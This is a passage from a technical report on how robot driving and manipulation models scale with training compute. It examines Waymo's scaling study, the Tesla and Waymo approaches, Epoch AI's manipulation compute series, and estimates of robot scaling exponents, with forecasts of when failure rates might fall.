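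Larger models already exist in robotics. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter robot model from Nvidia, needs two data-centre processors to produce about seven decisions a second, according to Chiam and colleagues. Nvidia's best robot computer has about a twentieth of that computing power and would produce less than one decision a second.

A data-centre processor installed in a car draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. An electric car that uses 250 watt-hours per mile and averages 20 miles an hour in a city draws 5 kilowatts, so adding one processor would shorten its range by about a fifth. The manufacturer also has to buy a processor for every car, whereas one training cluster serves the whole fleet. Running the model remotely avoids both problems but makes the car dependent on a radio link, and a car cannot wait for the signal to come back.

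Developers can still bring some of the benefit of a large training run to a small computer. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes training a large "teacher" model, then a smaller "student" that learns to imitate it and runs in the car. Waymo also uses vision-language models, which combine image recognition with text, to interpret unusual scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. It found these models too slow for steering and braking, so they only give hints to a faster system.

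### Waymo's scaling study

Waymo's researchers have also measured how driving models improve with compute. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict traffic. Each model receives five seconds of history, covering the road layout, the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users. It predicts how eight of those road users will move over the next 11 seconds. A separate perception system has already turned the camera images into a list of objects, so the models do not process images themselves.

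The data come from 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers in Waymo's cars. This took about 500,000 hours according to the paper's summary, or 447,000 according to its data table. Overlapping clips from these drives supplied 541 million training examples.

The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The researchers trained models of different sizes at each of seven compute budgets, spanning a little over two orders of magnitude, and found the best size for each budget. The best model size N and the best number of training examples D grew with compute C as follows:

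N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

| Training compute grows by | Best model size grows by | Best number of examples grows by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 18 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 78 | 21 |

Baniodeh and colleagues summarise this by saying that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as the data. They are comparing the exponents, whose ratio is 1.43, so with ten times as much data, the model should be about 27 times as large. The margins of error on the two exponents allow a ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.9.

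The prediction error fell roughly as a power law in compute, as it does for language models, but the measured points bend slightly, and a power law with an error floor fits them much better. Part of that floor may be unavoidable, because nobody can always tell whether the driver ahead is about to turn. The researchers also suspect too little data, too much overlap between examples, and the use of object lists instead of images as input, but they could not separate the effects of these causes.

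A model that predicts driving well may still drive badly. In an open-loop test, the model makes predictions from a recording, so its mistakes do not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, it drives a simulated car, other cars react, and one small error can lead to a situation that never occurs in the recordings. Several earlier studies had found that open-loop scores were a poor guide to closed-loop driving.

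To test this, Baniodeh and colleagues gave each model a route and a little extra training, then had it drive in 30-second simulated scenes. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible plans, and the car followed the chosen one until the next update. A scene counted as a failure if the car hit something or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Models trained with more compute failed less often, again along a curve that resembles a power law with a floor. The researchers think earlier studies missed the connection because those studies compared models of different designs, whereas the models in this one differed only in scale. They also warn that two orders of magnitude is too narrow a range to establish a law for driving performance.

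Smaller experiments also show gains from more data, but the gains level off sooner. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), models that imitate recorded driving improved with more data in a closed-loop simulator, then approached a plateau at around 20,000 scenes. Waymo's study used 60 million clips, so the plateau may be a limit of that model or simulator and is weak evidence of a limit to driving skill.

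In the study, the best driving model at a given training budget is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needs less on-board compute. Running the largest of the 84 models ten times a second, with 128 plans each time, takes roughly 4.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second, or about 3% of the rated speed of Hardware 3. The planning model alone would fit easily, but this rough count excludes perception, which has to process the camera images.

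The best model would eventually outgrow the car's computer. Suppose the computer can handle a model ten times as large as today's. By the fitted exponent, the best model reaches that size when training compute has grown 39-fold. At 4.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for robot manipulation, this takes about two and a half years, and people keep cars for much longer than that. Tesla has described the next version of its software as having roughly ten times more parameters than earlier ones, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Once the model reaches the computer's limit, developers can keep training a model of that size on more data, but each extra FLOP then reduces the error less than it would in a larger model.

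Baniodeh and colleagues also tested a cheaper source of data by training models only on the movements of other road users and evaluating them on Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observing other road users reduced the error as much as two to three miles of recorded driving by a safety driver. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

### From prediction error to an empty driver's seat

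Waymo's curve cannot be extended to predict when failures will become rare enough, because the study's failure count does not give a rate of crashes per mile. A car that hesitates too long at a junction fails a scene just as one that hits a cyclist does, and the researchers had selected the scenes for being interesting.

The error is also an average over ordinary driving, most of which is going straight. A model can lower it considerably by predicting common manoeuvres a little better, without improving in the situations that kill people. Road crashes in the United States cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's dataset would contain 0.07 deaths, so fatal crashes, the most important events to predict, are probably missing from the training data.

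Validation, the work of showing that a car is safe enough, is also difficult because fatal crashes are rare. A fleet with no fatal crashes would have to drive about 250 million miles before anyone could conclude, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human one. More training compute does not reduce that distance. Simulation can, if the simulated dangers resemble the real ones, and Waymo reports simulating tens of billions of miles. It uses a separate AI model, the Critic, to find bad driving in simulated and real trips, so that the driving model does not evaluate itself.

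Comparing rates of less severe crashes requires fewer miles. Waymo had covered more than 100 million driverless miles when its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claimed a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. This is the company's own comparison, but it rests on enough miles to be meaningful. Tesla described its driverless operations up to July 2026 as free of notable incidents, over 380,000 miles. An average American driver covers roughly half a million miles per crash reported to the police, so Tesla's record is too short to show much about whether its cars are safer or less safe than human drivers.

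Companies also get permission one area at a time. Tesla's cars carry passengers in Texas and Florida with nobody in the driver's seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's permit rules still require Tesla to put a safety driver in each car, although Waymo runs driverless taxis there. A forecast of "driverless service" therefore has to specify a place and a company. A separate estimate of how reliability grows with compute would still not include the months a company spends testing in a new city.

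### Waymo's route and Tesla's

Waymo combines cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distances by laser. It also maps each city in detail beforehand, so that the car's computer can devote its processing to whatever has changed. It has gradually merged many specialised programs into a few large models, but a separate layer of software still checks every planned movement against physical limits and traffic law and can block it.

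Tesla relies on cameras and has dropped the radar and ultrasonic sensors it advertised in 2016. One neural network turns the images into steering commands, a design known as end-to-end. On the April 2024 call, Musk argued that people built the road network for eyes and "biological neural nets", so cameras and artificial neural nets are the natural substitute. The approach also keeps the cars cheap. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, sells for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription.

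Waymo says it has tried pure end-to-end systems and rejected them. Its head of on-board software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that such systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. He added that better AI cannot make up for what the sensors fail to detect. Waymo also considers it a mistake to start from a driver-assistance system and improve it until the driver can leave, because a supervising human may compensate in situations that the car could not have handled alone. Axios points out that Waymo benefits from these arguments, since the standards Waymo recommends favour the company with the longest record.

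| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | cameras, radar, lidar | cameras |
| Software | several large models and a separate safety check | one end-to-end network |
| Driverless miles | more than 200 million by August 2026 | nearly 2 million by the end of September 2026 |
| Vehicles registered in Texas, 17 November 2026 | 1,321 | 1,507 |

Tesla's driverless service is new and growing fast. In June 2026 it had about 50 cars in Austin while Waymo had more than 250, according to city officials' figures in Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). Musk had promised to remove all safety monitors there by the end of 2025. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) dates their removal to August 2026, when a volunteer tracking site found no supervisor in the car on any of the 170 rides it had logged in two weeks. According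 to the article, remote human drivers had been connected to some earlier rides that looked unsupervised.

The Texas register of automated vehicles listed 42 Teslas when it became public in late May (Teslarati, *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip*, 2026) and 1,507 by 17 November (Teslarati, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026). Registration only permits a company to run a car, and the register does not show how many of the cars carry passengers. On 19 November, Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public in Dallas; Austin was the first city to have them (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026).

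These cars count against Waymo's position. Cameras and an end-to-end network can evidently drive a taxi with nobody in it, at least in the areas Tesla has chosen. Tesla will need many more miles to establish whether its cars are as safe as Waymo's, which have driven about a hundred times as far.

Tesla has come closer to Waymo's way of expanding. In October 2026 its robotaxis covered parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads rather than motorways. Tesla now forecasts that unsupervised driving may begin for private owners in the second quarter of 2027. According to UA.News, it would work only inside the robotaxi zones and only in cars that their owners have added to Tesla's network. That would be Level 4 automation, short of the Level 5 that Tesla promised in 2016.

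## Epoch AI's training-compute series for robot manipulation, 2018–2025

Manipulation is the work a robot does with its arms and hands, such as folding laundry or plugging in a cable. The 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute used in earlier sections comes from Epoch AI's data on manipulation models. Recalculating the rate from Epoch's public estimates confirms it as an average for 2018 to 2025, but the largest models in the data date from 2022.

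### Which models are in the series

Epoch AI built the series in four steps:

1. Collect candidates from two online lists of robotics papers, two robotics experts and its own database, and add notable works that these had missed.
2. Keep the models that someone tested on a manipulation task with a real robot.
3. Estimate their training compute. For most of the papers, Epoch AI could not clearly get within 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 31, and many models dropped out for this reason. That left 26 estimates.
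4. Apply a "rolling top five". A model counts as leading if, when it came out, it was among the five with the most training compute so far. This left 14 models.

The last step also makes the first five models qualify automatically, however small they are. CLIPort, a 2021 model from the University of Washington and Nvidia, counts as leading although it has the lowest training-compute estimate of all 26.

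| Leading model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | June 2018 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's block-turning hand | August 2018 | 2.2 × 10^20 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10^20 | 2.2 |
| CLIPort | September 2021 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 0.0004 |
| Gato | May 2022 | 4.0 × 10^21 | 0.2 |
| Inner Monologue | July 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 100 |
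| PaLM-SayCan | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 90 |
| LATTE | September 2022 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 0.35 |
| PaLM-E-12b | March 2023 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.2 |
| RT-2 | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 5 |
| RT-2-X | October 2023 | 6.0 × 10^23 | 4 |
| GR00T N1 | March 2025 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GR00T N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| Cosmos, fine-tuned for a robot arm | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 0.75 |

The 12 excluded models include some of the best known. Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 are each estimated to have taken 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and Figure's Helix 8.8 × 10^22.

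### Recomputing the growth factor

The fitted line runs from 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP on 1 January 2018 to 2.3 × 10^24 on 1 August 2025, a period of 7.58 years:

g = (2.3 × 10^24 / 2.7 × 10^19)^(1/7.58) = 85,000^(1/7.58) ≈ 4.5

An ordinary least-squares fit to the 14 rounded values in the table gives 4.4, so the published line is easy to reproduce.

Epoch AI measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 14 points at random from the original 14, allowing repeats, and fitting a line to each sample. The published band covers the middle 90% of these lines. In August 2025 it runs from 5.7 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 21. The textbook formula for regression error gives a 90% interval for g itself of roughly 2.2 to 8.8. The towel-folding robot from the first section needed 1,024 times as much compute. An increase of that size takes 4.6 years at the central rate and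 between 3.2 and 8.8 years at rates within that interval.

The interval is wide because the points scatter around the trend line by a factor of about 24 at one standard deviation. It also assumes a constant growth rate for the whole period. If growth slowed during that time, the average rate is a poor guide to the next few years, even if the estimate is precise.

### No growth at the top since 2022

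Inner Monologue and PaLM-SayCan, both from Google, used the language model PaLM to decide what the robot should do next, while separate, much smaller policies moved the arm. Epoch AI lists each at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches PaLM's training compute to two digits. No later model in the data reached that figure. All 11 models from 2024 and 2025 lie below the fitted line, and the last model above the line was RT-2-X in October 2023.

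Epoch AI calls PaLM-SayCan a major outlier, but removing both PaLM systems leaves 12 points and g still at 4.4. The two systems appeared near the middle of the period, so they raise the whole line without changing its slope. Without them, the line falls by about half, to 10^24 FLOP in August 2025.

The recent growth rate is much more fragile. From RT-2 in July 2023 to the Cosmos-based model in June 2025, compute grew by a factor of 2.5 in 1.9 years, or 1.6-fold a year. Extending the two rates to January 2030 gives very different results:

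- 2.3 × 10^24 × 4.5^4.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP
- 1.4 × 10^24 × 1.6^4.6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The second is smaller by a factor of 140. At 1.6-fold growth, the towel-folding robot would take 14.6 years.

Even the 1.6 may be too high, because researchers at Meta built the Cosmos-based model only as a comparison for their own model, V-JEPA 2-AC. They fine-tuned Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video, on recordings of a robot arm and described the results in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). With both models, a program considered possible movements, had the model predict the outcome of each, and chose the movement whose predicted outcome was closest to a picture of the goal. In ten trials per task, the robot using Cosmos never picked up a cup or a box and put it in the right place. With V-JEPA 2-AC, which Epoch AI estimates took about a sixtieth of the compute to train, it succeeded in 80% of trials with the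 cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos also needed four minutes to choose each movement, even though the program considered only a tenth as many candidates as with V-JEPA 2-AC.

Excluding the Cosmos-based model, the 2025 model with the most training compute is Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. It used 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as RT-2, so the maximum did not grow in two years.

### Upstream compute and robot-specific compute

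Epoch AI counts upstream compute in full because upstream models help a robot with perception and planning. It does not adjust for how much they help. PaLM therefore appears in its charts three times, once as a frontier language model and twice as a robot system.

The robot-specific part of a model's training compute is usually much smaller than the total. Epoch AI looked at this part separately for ten of the 26 models. The largest was about 10^23 FLOP, for GR00T N1.5, or 17% of that model's total. That much compute would cost about $250,000 at the 2023 rate of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

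GR00T N1's reported chip time allows a rough check of its listed training compute. *GR00T N1* (2025) reports 50,000 chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia H100s, each rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Epoch AI's guide to its database, *Estimation*, says large training runs typically reach 30–50% of the rated speed. This gives 5 to 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 40–65% of the model's listed total. Nvidia used up to 1,024 chips for a single model, enough to finish such a run in about two days.

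OpenAI trained its Rubik's cube hand from scratch, so all 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP were robot-specific. Robot-specific compute grew about 116-fold in the 5.7 years between that system and GR00T N1.5, or 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2030. Two endpoints are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that about half of the growth in the main series, on a logarithmic scale, came from starting with increasingly large upstream models.

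Whether upstream compute deserves full weight depends on how much it adds to robot capability. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, an Epoch AI report on robot capabilities, point out that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained model. They also cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks. This is good evidence that broad pretraining helps, but it does not show that a robot gains much from a larger language model. The blogger ameliakmichael, in *how frontier ai models could leapfrog*, argues that it usually doesn't, because once a vision-language model can recognise the objects on a table, a better one does little to improve the robot's movements. The post cites π0, which uses a vision-language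 model with 3 billion parameters, and Helix, which uses one with 7 billion.

If that is right, a FLOP of upstream compute improves a robot much less than a FLOP of robot training, and adding the two together can mislead. The problem will grow if robots start to use the largest models directly. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models and that Elon Musk wants Grok to coordinate Tesla's Optimus humanoids. Under the rule, a robot that took its plans from Grok 4 would count as having 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, even though its grip would be no better than before. The fitted line does not reach that level until early 2029.

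The data also seem to include an exception to the rule, CLIPort, which recognises objects with CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs, going through them 32 times. CLIPort's 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP would allow about 2 × 10^8 FLOP for each pair on each pass, less than a standard image network needs to process one picture, so the estimate probably leaves out CLIP's training. Including it would raise CLIPort's compute at least a hundredfold and lower g from 4.4 to about 4.2.

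### Simulation and generated data

Leaving out the compute for simulations and generated data greatly lowers the estimate for GR00T N1. Nvidia's Cosmos models produced some of its training data, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest of them took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Adding that would raise GR00T N1 from a tenth of the fitted line to more than twice the line, giving it the most training compute of any model in the data. But a video model can produce data for many robot models, so counting all of its training compute toward one of them overstates that model's total.

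Early models also have hidden compute. By the rough estimate in the section on simulation, OpenAI's simulator for the Rubik's cube hand probably used more compute than the training did. Adding it raises a point at the start of the series and flattens the line, while adding Cosmos raises a point at the end and steepens it. With both changes, g is 4.7.

This exclusion affects some developers more than others. Rivière and Denain cite Skild AI as pretraining on simulations of many kinds of robot, and 1X as starting from a video generator. The series includes all the compute used to train a video generator that is part of the robot's model, but excludes the compute used to run a simulator, even if the simulator supplies all of a policy's experience. An industry shift from one approach to the other would therefore look like a change in compute growth.

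### How much the choices matter

The table below gives least-squares fits to the published points, changing one choice at a time. The exception is the row for robot-specific compute, which uses only two points.

| What goes into the fit | g | FLOP in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 leading models | 4.4 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Without the two PaLM systems | 4.4 | 6.5 × 10^26 |
| Without CLIPort | 4.0 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
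| All 26 models | 2.9 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Simulation and generated data added for the cube hand and GR00T N1 | 4.7 | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| Block-turning hand recalculated from its operations | 5.9 | 9 × 10^27 |
| Robot-specific compute only, 2019–2025 | 2.3 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Leading models since May 2022 | 1.7 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Leading models since July 2022 | 1.1 | 8 × 10^23 |

The row for the block-turning hand replaces a single estimate with the 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP calculated in the section on simulation. Because the point is at the start of the series, this change affects g more than both PaLM systems together. Epoch AI generally prefers to count operations when a paper gives enough detail, since estimates from hardware require a guess about how fully the chips were used.

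The fit to all 26 models shows compute growth for a typical published model, which has been slower than growth among the largest. In the last two rows, moving the starting date by two months, from Gato to Inner Monologue, lowers g from 1.7 to 1.1. Starting in July 2022 biases g downward because the record was set that month, and with only nine points the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.0. That interval still excludes 4.5, so the published estimates favour slower growth after 2022.

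### Missing models

The slowdown could also be due to missing data. The models that Epoch AI could not estimate include Gemini Robotics, which Google announced in March 2025 and based on Gemini 2.0. Google has not published the training compute. If Gemini 2.0 took as much compute as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Gemini Robotics would have six times the compute of the PaLM systems. The long-run g would rise only from 4.4 to 4.8, but growth since RT-2 would rise from 1.6-fold to almost 8-fold a year. Google may have used a smaller Gemini model, which would reduce the effect.

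Limited disclosure is a serious weakness of the slow estimate. Under the upstream rule, the largest robot models come from companies that own the largest general models, and these companies now publish few details about them. Epoch AI searched papers and industry news up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger training runs, but such evidence would be hard to find if the companies kept it private. Robot-specific compute is less exposed to this problem in principle, because estimating it doesn't require knowing how Google trained Gemini, but few companies publish those figures either.

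The manipulation series still ends in June 2025. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's overview of its work, lists newer analyses, but none of them extends the series. According to the overview, Epoch AI's main database held more than 3,700 models on 24 November 2026.

Several papers from 2026 report their hardware and training time, so their robot-specific compute can be estimated. The estimates in the table are based on the assumption that each chip ran at a third of its rated speed.

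| Training run | Hardware and time | Robot-specific compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy, four tasks on a real two-armed robot | 8 H100s, 48 hours | 5 × 10^20 |
| SelfWAM | 64 A800s, about 30 hours | 7 × 10^20 |
| Cosmos Policy, simulated kitchen tasks | 32 H100s, 48 hours | 2 × 10^21 |
| A world model for several types of robot | 64 H200s, about 4 days | 7 × 10^21 |

The figures come from *Cosmos Policy* (2026), *SelfWAM* (2026) and *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026). All these runs used well under the 10^23 FLOP of GR00T N1.5. They are research projects and provide little evidence about the largest runs in industry, but they show how much upstream and robot-specific compute can differ. The real-robot version of Cosmos Policy was trained on 185 demonstrations. If its upstream model took as much compute as the older Cosmos model in Epoch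 AI's data, the robot-specific part was about one three-thousandth of the total.

For some larger models, developers report hours of data instead. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) lists 61,300 hours, 5,360 of them showing robots, for one training stage of Nvidia's Cosmos 3, and about 16,000 hours of robot manipulation for LingBot-VA. According to the paper, these figures measure neither compute nor how many times a model went through the data. Converting them to FLOP would also require the number of tokens per hour of video, which depends on resolution and frame rate.

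### The hundredfold gap

On 6 August 2025, Epoch AI's trend line for training compute was about 100 times as high for frontier AI models as for robot manipulation models. The frontier line had passed manipulation's August 2025 level in September 2022, so manipulation was almost three years behind. The gap has widened from a factor of 44 at the start of 2018 because frontier compute grew slightly faster.

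The factor of 100 compares two fitted lines, and the line for robots was higher than the training compute of every robot model at the time. The gap between actual models is larger. Grok 4 took about 360 times as much compute as the Cosmos-based model and about 5,000 times as much as the robot-specific training of GR00T N1.5.

Epoch AI interprets the gap as a compute overhang. Many of the strongest manipulation models come from companies that also train much larger frontier models, so these companies could have used far more compute on robots. Epoch AI thinks they didn't because the extra compute would not have been effective, probably because of hardware constraints and a lack of robot data. It bases the claim about data on public commentary and correspondence with robotics experts.

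Companies such as Google and Nvidia clearly had access to more compute, but they may not have been willing to use it for robots. A company can earn back the cost of a language model from subscriptions within months, while a household robot has few customers until it works reliably. Developers may also be limited by the size of model that the robot's own computer can run. Weak commercial incentives, limits on model size and a shortage of data could each explain the unused compute, and collecting more data would ease only the last.

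An overhang can make forecasts too slow or too fast. If the shortage eases, developers could scale up compute a hundredfold at once, which would take about three years on the fitted line, so a forecast based on that line would be too slow. If the shortage persists, more compute adds little capability, and a forecast that multiplies compute growth by a scaling exponent will be too fast. Developers would then also have little reason to keep the trend going.

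Even using the entire compute overhang would have a limited effect in the towel-folding example. With an exponent of 0.2 and no error floor, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate from 40% to 16%. A 5,000-fold increase, which matches the larger gap, cuts it to 7%, but many industrial uses require a failure rate of 1% or less.

Frontier models could end the data shortage. ameliakmichael suggests that a sufficiently capable one might build far more realistic simulations, work out robot movements from existing video, or invent better training methods. Any of these could make a forecast based on current robot trends too pessimistic. But ameliakmichael also notes that coding agents have become very useful elsewhere without dramatically speeding up robotics, which may mean that progress requires more real-world data. If the shortage ended, developers would put the idle computing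 power to work, and robot-specific compute should grow much faster than its past rate of 2.3-fold a year.

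## How much robot success rates improve with compute

A projection needs a scaling exponent as well as a growth rate for compute. Sartor and Thompson estimated exponents for robots from 327 papers, mostly on manipulation, and their average exponent for compute is 0.141. At that value, halving the failure rate takes about 136 times as much compute. But all their compute fits come from a single paper, so the average is weak evidence about robots in general.

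### The exponents

Sartor and Thompson searched the papers for success rates reported at different levels of data, model size or compute, and found them in only 13%. They fitted a separate curve with an error floor to each comparison that had at least three points. They focused on the 87% of comparisons with exponents between 0 and 1.

| What grows | Fits | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median | Growth that halves the error, at the median |
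|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.276 | 0.236–0.317 | 0.217 | 24-fold |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 | 0.155–0.337 | 0.172 | 56-fold |
| Compute | 24 | 0.141 | 0.093–0.189 | 0.105 | 736-fold |

The paper describes the last column as the growth needed for "doubling performance". Strictly, growth by these factors halves the failure rate, and it does so only if the error floor is zero.

Extra data helped much more on tasks that the policy had seen in training than on unseen ones. The mean data exponent was 0.389 for seen tasks and 0.155 for unseen tasks, so halving the failure rate takes about 6 times as much data on seen tasks and 88 times as much on unseen ones. The seen group has 15 fits and the unseen group has 27, so the policies are not matched one to one, and some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks. When Sartor and Thompson kept only the curves that fitted well,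 the unseen exponent rose to 0.215, but halving the failure rate would still take about 25 times as much data.

### One paper behind the compute exponent

The 24 compute fits all use results from *TAIL* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which studied how to adapt a large pretrained model to new robot tasks. The model learns by imitation, copying recorded demonstrations. *TAIL* trained small add-on networks, called adapters, instead of retraining the whole model for each task. The results cover six groups of tasks and four adaptation methods, which gives 24 combinations.

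Only the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, varied. Sartor and Thompson converted the epochs into FLOP using the reported hardware and training times. The runs range from 4.4 × 10^16 to 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, and in a typical comparison the largest run used 50 times as much compute as the smallest.

These exponents therefore measure the effect of training longer on the same demonstrations. In the usual scaling law for compute, the model and the dataset both grow. Gains should run out sooner with a fixed dataset, so 0.141 could be too low for a developer who also collects more data.

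The formula from the first section, γ = αβ/(α + β), provides a rough check on the measured mean compute exponent of 0.141. Using the mean exponents for model size (0.246) and data (0.276), the formula gives 0.130, which is close. The three averages come from different papers and tasks, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but the check provides no evidence that 0.141 is far too low.

Sartor and Thompson also report that pretraining benefits more from compute than fine-tuning does, with exponents of 0.304 and 0.109. But their four pretraining fits have the same mean, median and interval as their four fits for kitchen tasks, so the two groups are almost certainly the same fits. The kitchen tasks, rather than pretraining, could therefore explain the higher exponent.

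### From 33% failures to 1%

Across all 424 comparisons, including those with only two points, the best success rate averaged 67%. Suppose a robot starts there, at 33% failures, and the target is the 1% that many industrial and home uses require. The floor is zero and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's manipulation series. The waiting time is

t = ln(33 / 1) / (γ × ln 4.5) = 3.50 / (1.504 × γ)

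| Task group in the compute fits | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Years from 33% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.304 | 0.070 to 0.538 | 7.6 |
| Goals | 0.160 | 0.055 to 0.266 | 14.5 |
| Spatial | 0.114 | −0.015 to 0.244 | 20.4 |
| Objects | 0.114 | −0.046 to 0.273 | 20.4 |
| Living room | 0.105 | 0.010 to 0.200 | 22.1 |
| Study (the room) | 0.050 | −0.017 to 0.117 | 46.5 |
| All 24 fits | 0.141 | 0.093 to 0.189 | 16.5 |

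The forecast wait ranges from about 8 to about 47 years, depending on the task group. For three of the six groups, the exponent's interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with extra training having no effect. Using the average exponent also obscures how long the slow groups take. It gives a wait of 16.5 years, but the average of the six groups' waits is 22 years.

An error floor makes the outlook worse. If 2% of attempts fail for reasons that compute cannot remove, such as a gripper that slips on wet objects, the robot never reaches a 1% failure rate, whatever the exponent. Reaching 3% takes 16 years, compared with 11 without the floor.

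### Why the result is not a forecast

Sartor and Thompson wanted to know how models generally improve and how efficiently. They state that they did not aim to predict a model's performance from given inputs, so using their average to forecast a date goes beyond their purpose.

It also extrapolates far beyond the measurements. At an exponent of 0.141, cutting the failure rate from 33% to 1% takes 6 × 10^10 times as much compute. Starting from the largest run in the fits, that comes to about 6 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 1,300 times what Grok 4 took. But the 4.5-fold annual growth rate describes much larger models. Starting from Epoch AI's fitted line for August 2025, 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the requirement is 1.4 × 10^35 FLOP. That would take the largest known data centre about 18 million years, and compute cannot grow 4.5-fold a year for long enough to reach it.

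Epoch AI's growth rate includes upstream compute, while the exponent covers only the training in *TAIL* itself. Using the 2.3-fold yearly growth in robot-specific compute lengthens the wait from 16.5 years to 30, but that growth rate is based on only two models.

Leaving out upstream compute would also be a mistake, because it can make a very large difference to a robot's performance. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to pour water from a bottle into a mug. It scored 0.90 out of 1 with a pretrained image network and 0.03 with the same network trained from scratch. Using a larger pretrained image network raised the score from 0.66 to 0.90 across three sizes, but using a larger network to generate the movements did not raise it. An exponent for adapter training cannot capture these gains, and nobody knows how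 far they continue.

### What distorts the exponents

An exponent depends on the error floor fitted with it. Suppose failures fall from 60% to 40% when data grow tenfold. The exponent is 0.18 with a floor of zero, 0.48 with a floor of 30%, and 0.11 with a floor of −30%. A failure rate cannot be negative, but Sartor and Thompson allowed negative floors. Of the 33 steepest data fits in their appendix, 21 have one, and the lowest is −45%. The calculation above is inconsistent because it averages exponents fitted with different floors and then sets the floor to zero.

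The close fit of their curves is weak support for the power law, because a curve with three adjustable numbers (a starting level, an exponent and a floor) can usually pass through three points exactly. The power law explains a median of 93% of the variation in the data comparisons, compared with 60% for a straight line, which has only two adjustable numbers.

Researchers often test a policy only 10 to 50 times, which is too few to measure the scaling exponent precisely. Suppose that ten times as much data cuts the true failure rate from 40% to 20%, for an exponent of 0.30. With 20 trials per policy, the 95% interval for the measured exponent is roughly −0.15 to 0.75. With 100 trials each, it is still 0.10 to 0.50. High reliability takes even more trials to measure, since showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time requires 299 successes in a row.

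**Selective reporting.** Chance alone will make some larger models look worse than smaller ones. Leaving out those comparisons, or dropping negative exponents from an analysis, raises the average exponent. Sartor and Thompson suspect that researchers tend to report the tasks on which their models succeed. Sartor and Thompson's own analysis includes only exponents between 0 and 1, which raises the average by excluding negative exponents but lowers it by excluding the steepest improvements.

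**Correlated trajectories.** A trajectory is one recorded attempt at a task. A thousand trajectories from one kitchen contain much less information than one from each of a thousand kitchens, though both count as a thousand demonstrations. *Physical AI* notes that much of a robot dataset therefore behaves like repeated data. If a lab expands its dataset with near-copies, the fitted exponent understates what new data could achieve. If the test scenes overlap with the training scenes, as they often do in robotics, the exponent overstates how much performance will improve in a new home.

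The mean data exponent is 0.357 on real robots and 0.262 on simulated ones. This difference is unlikely to mean that real robots learn faster, because real trials are expensive and researchers may choose tasks on which they expect progress. The definition of success also varies between papers, and lifting a block is not comparable with clearing a table.

### Prediction error as a substitute

Real trials are slow because someone has to watch the robot and put the objects back after each attempt. Researchers would prefer to measure how well a model predicts recorded behaviour, which takes only a computer, but a lower prediction loss does not always mean a higher success rate.

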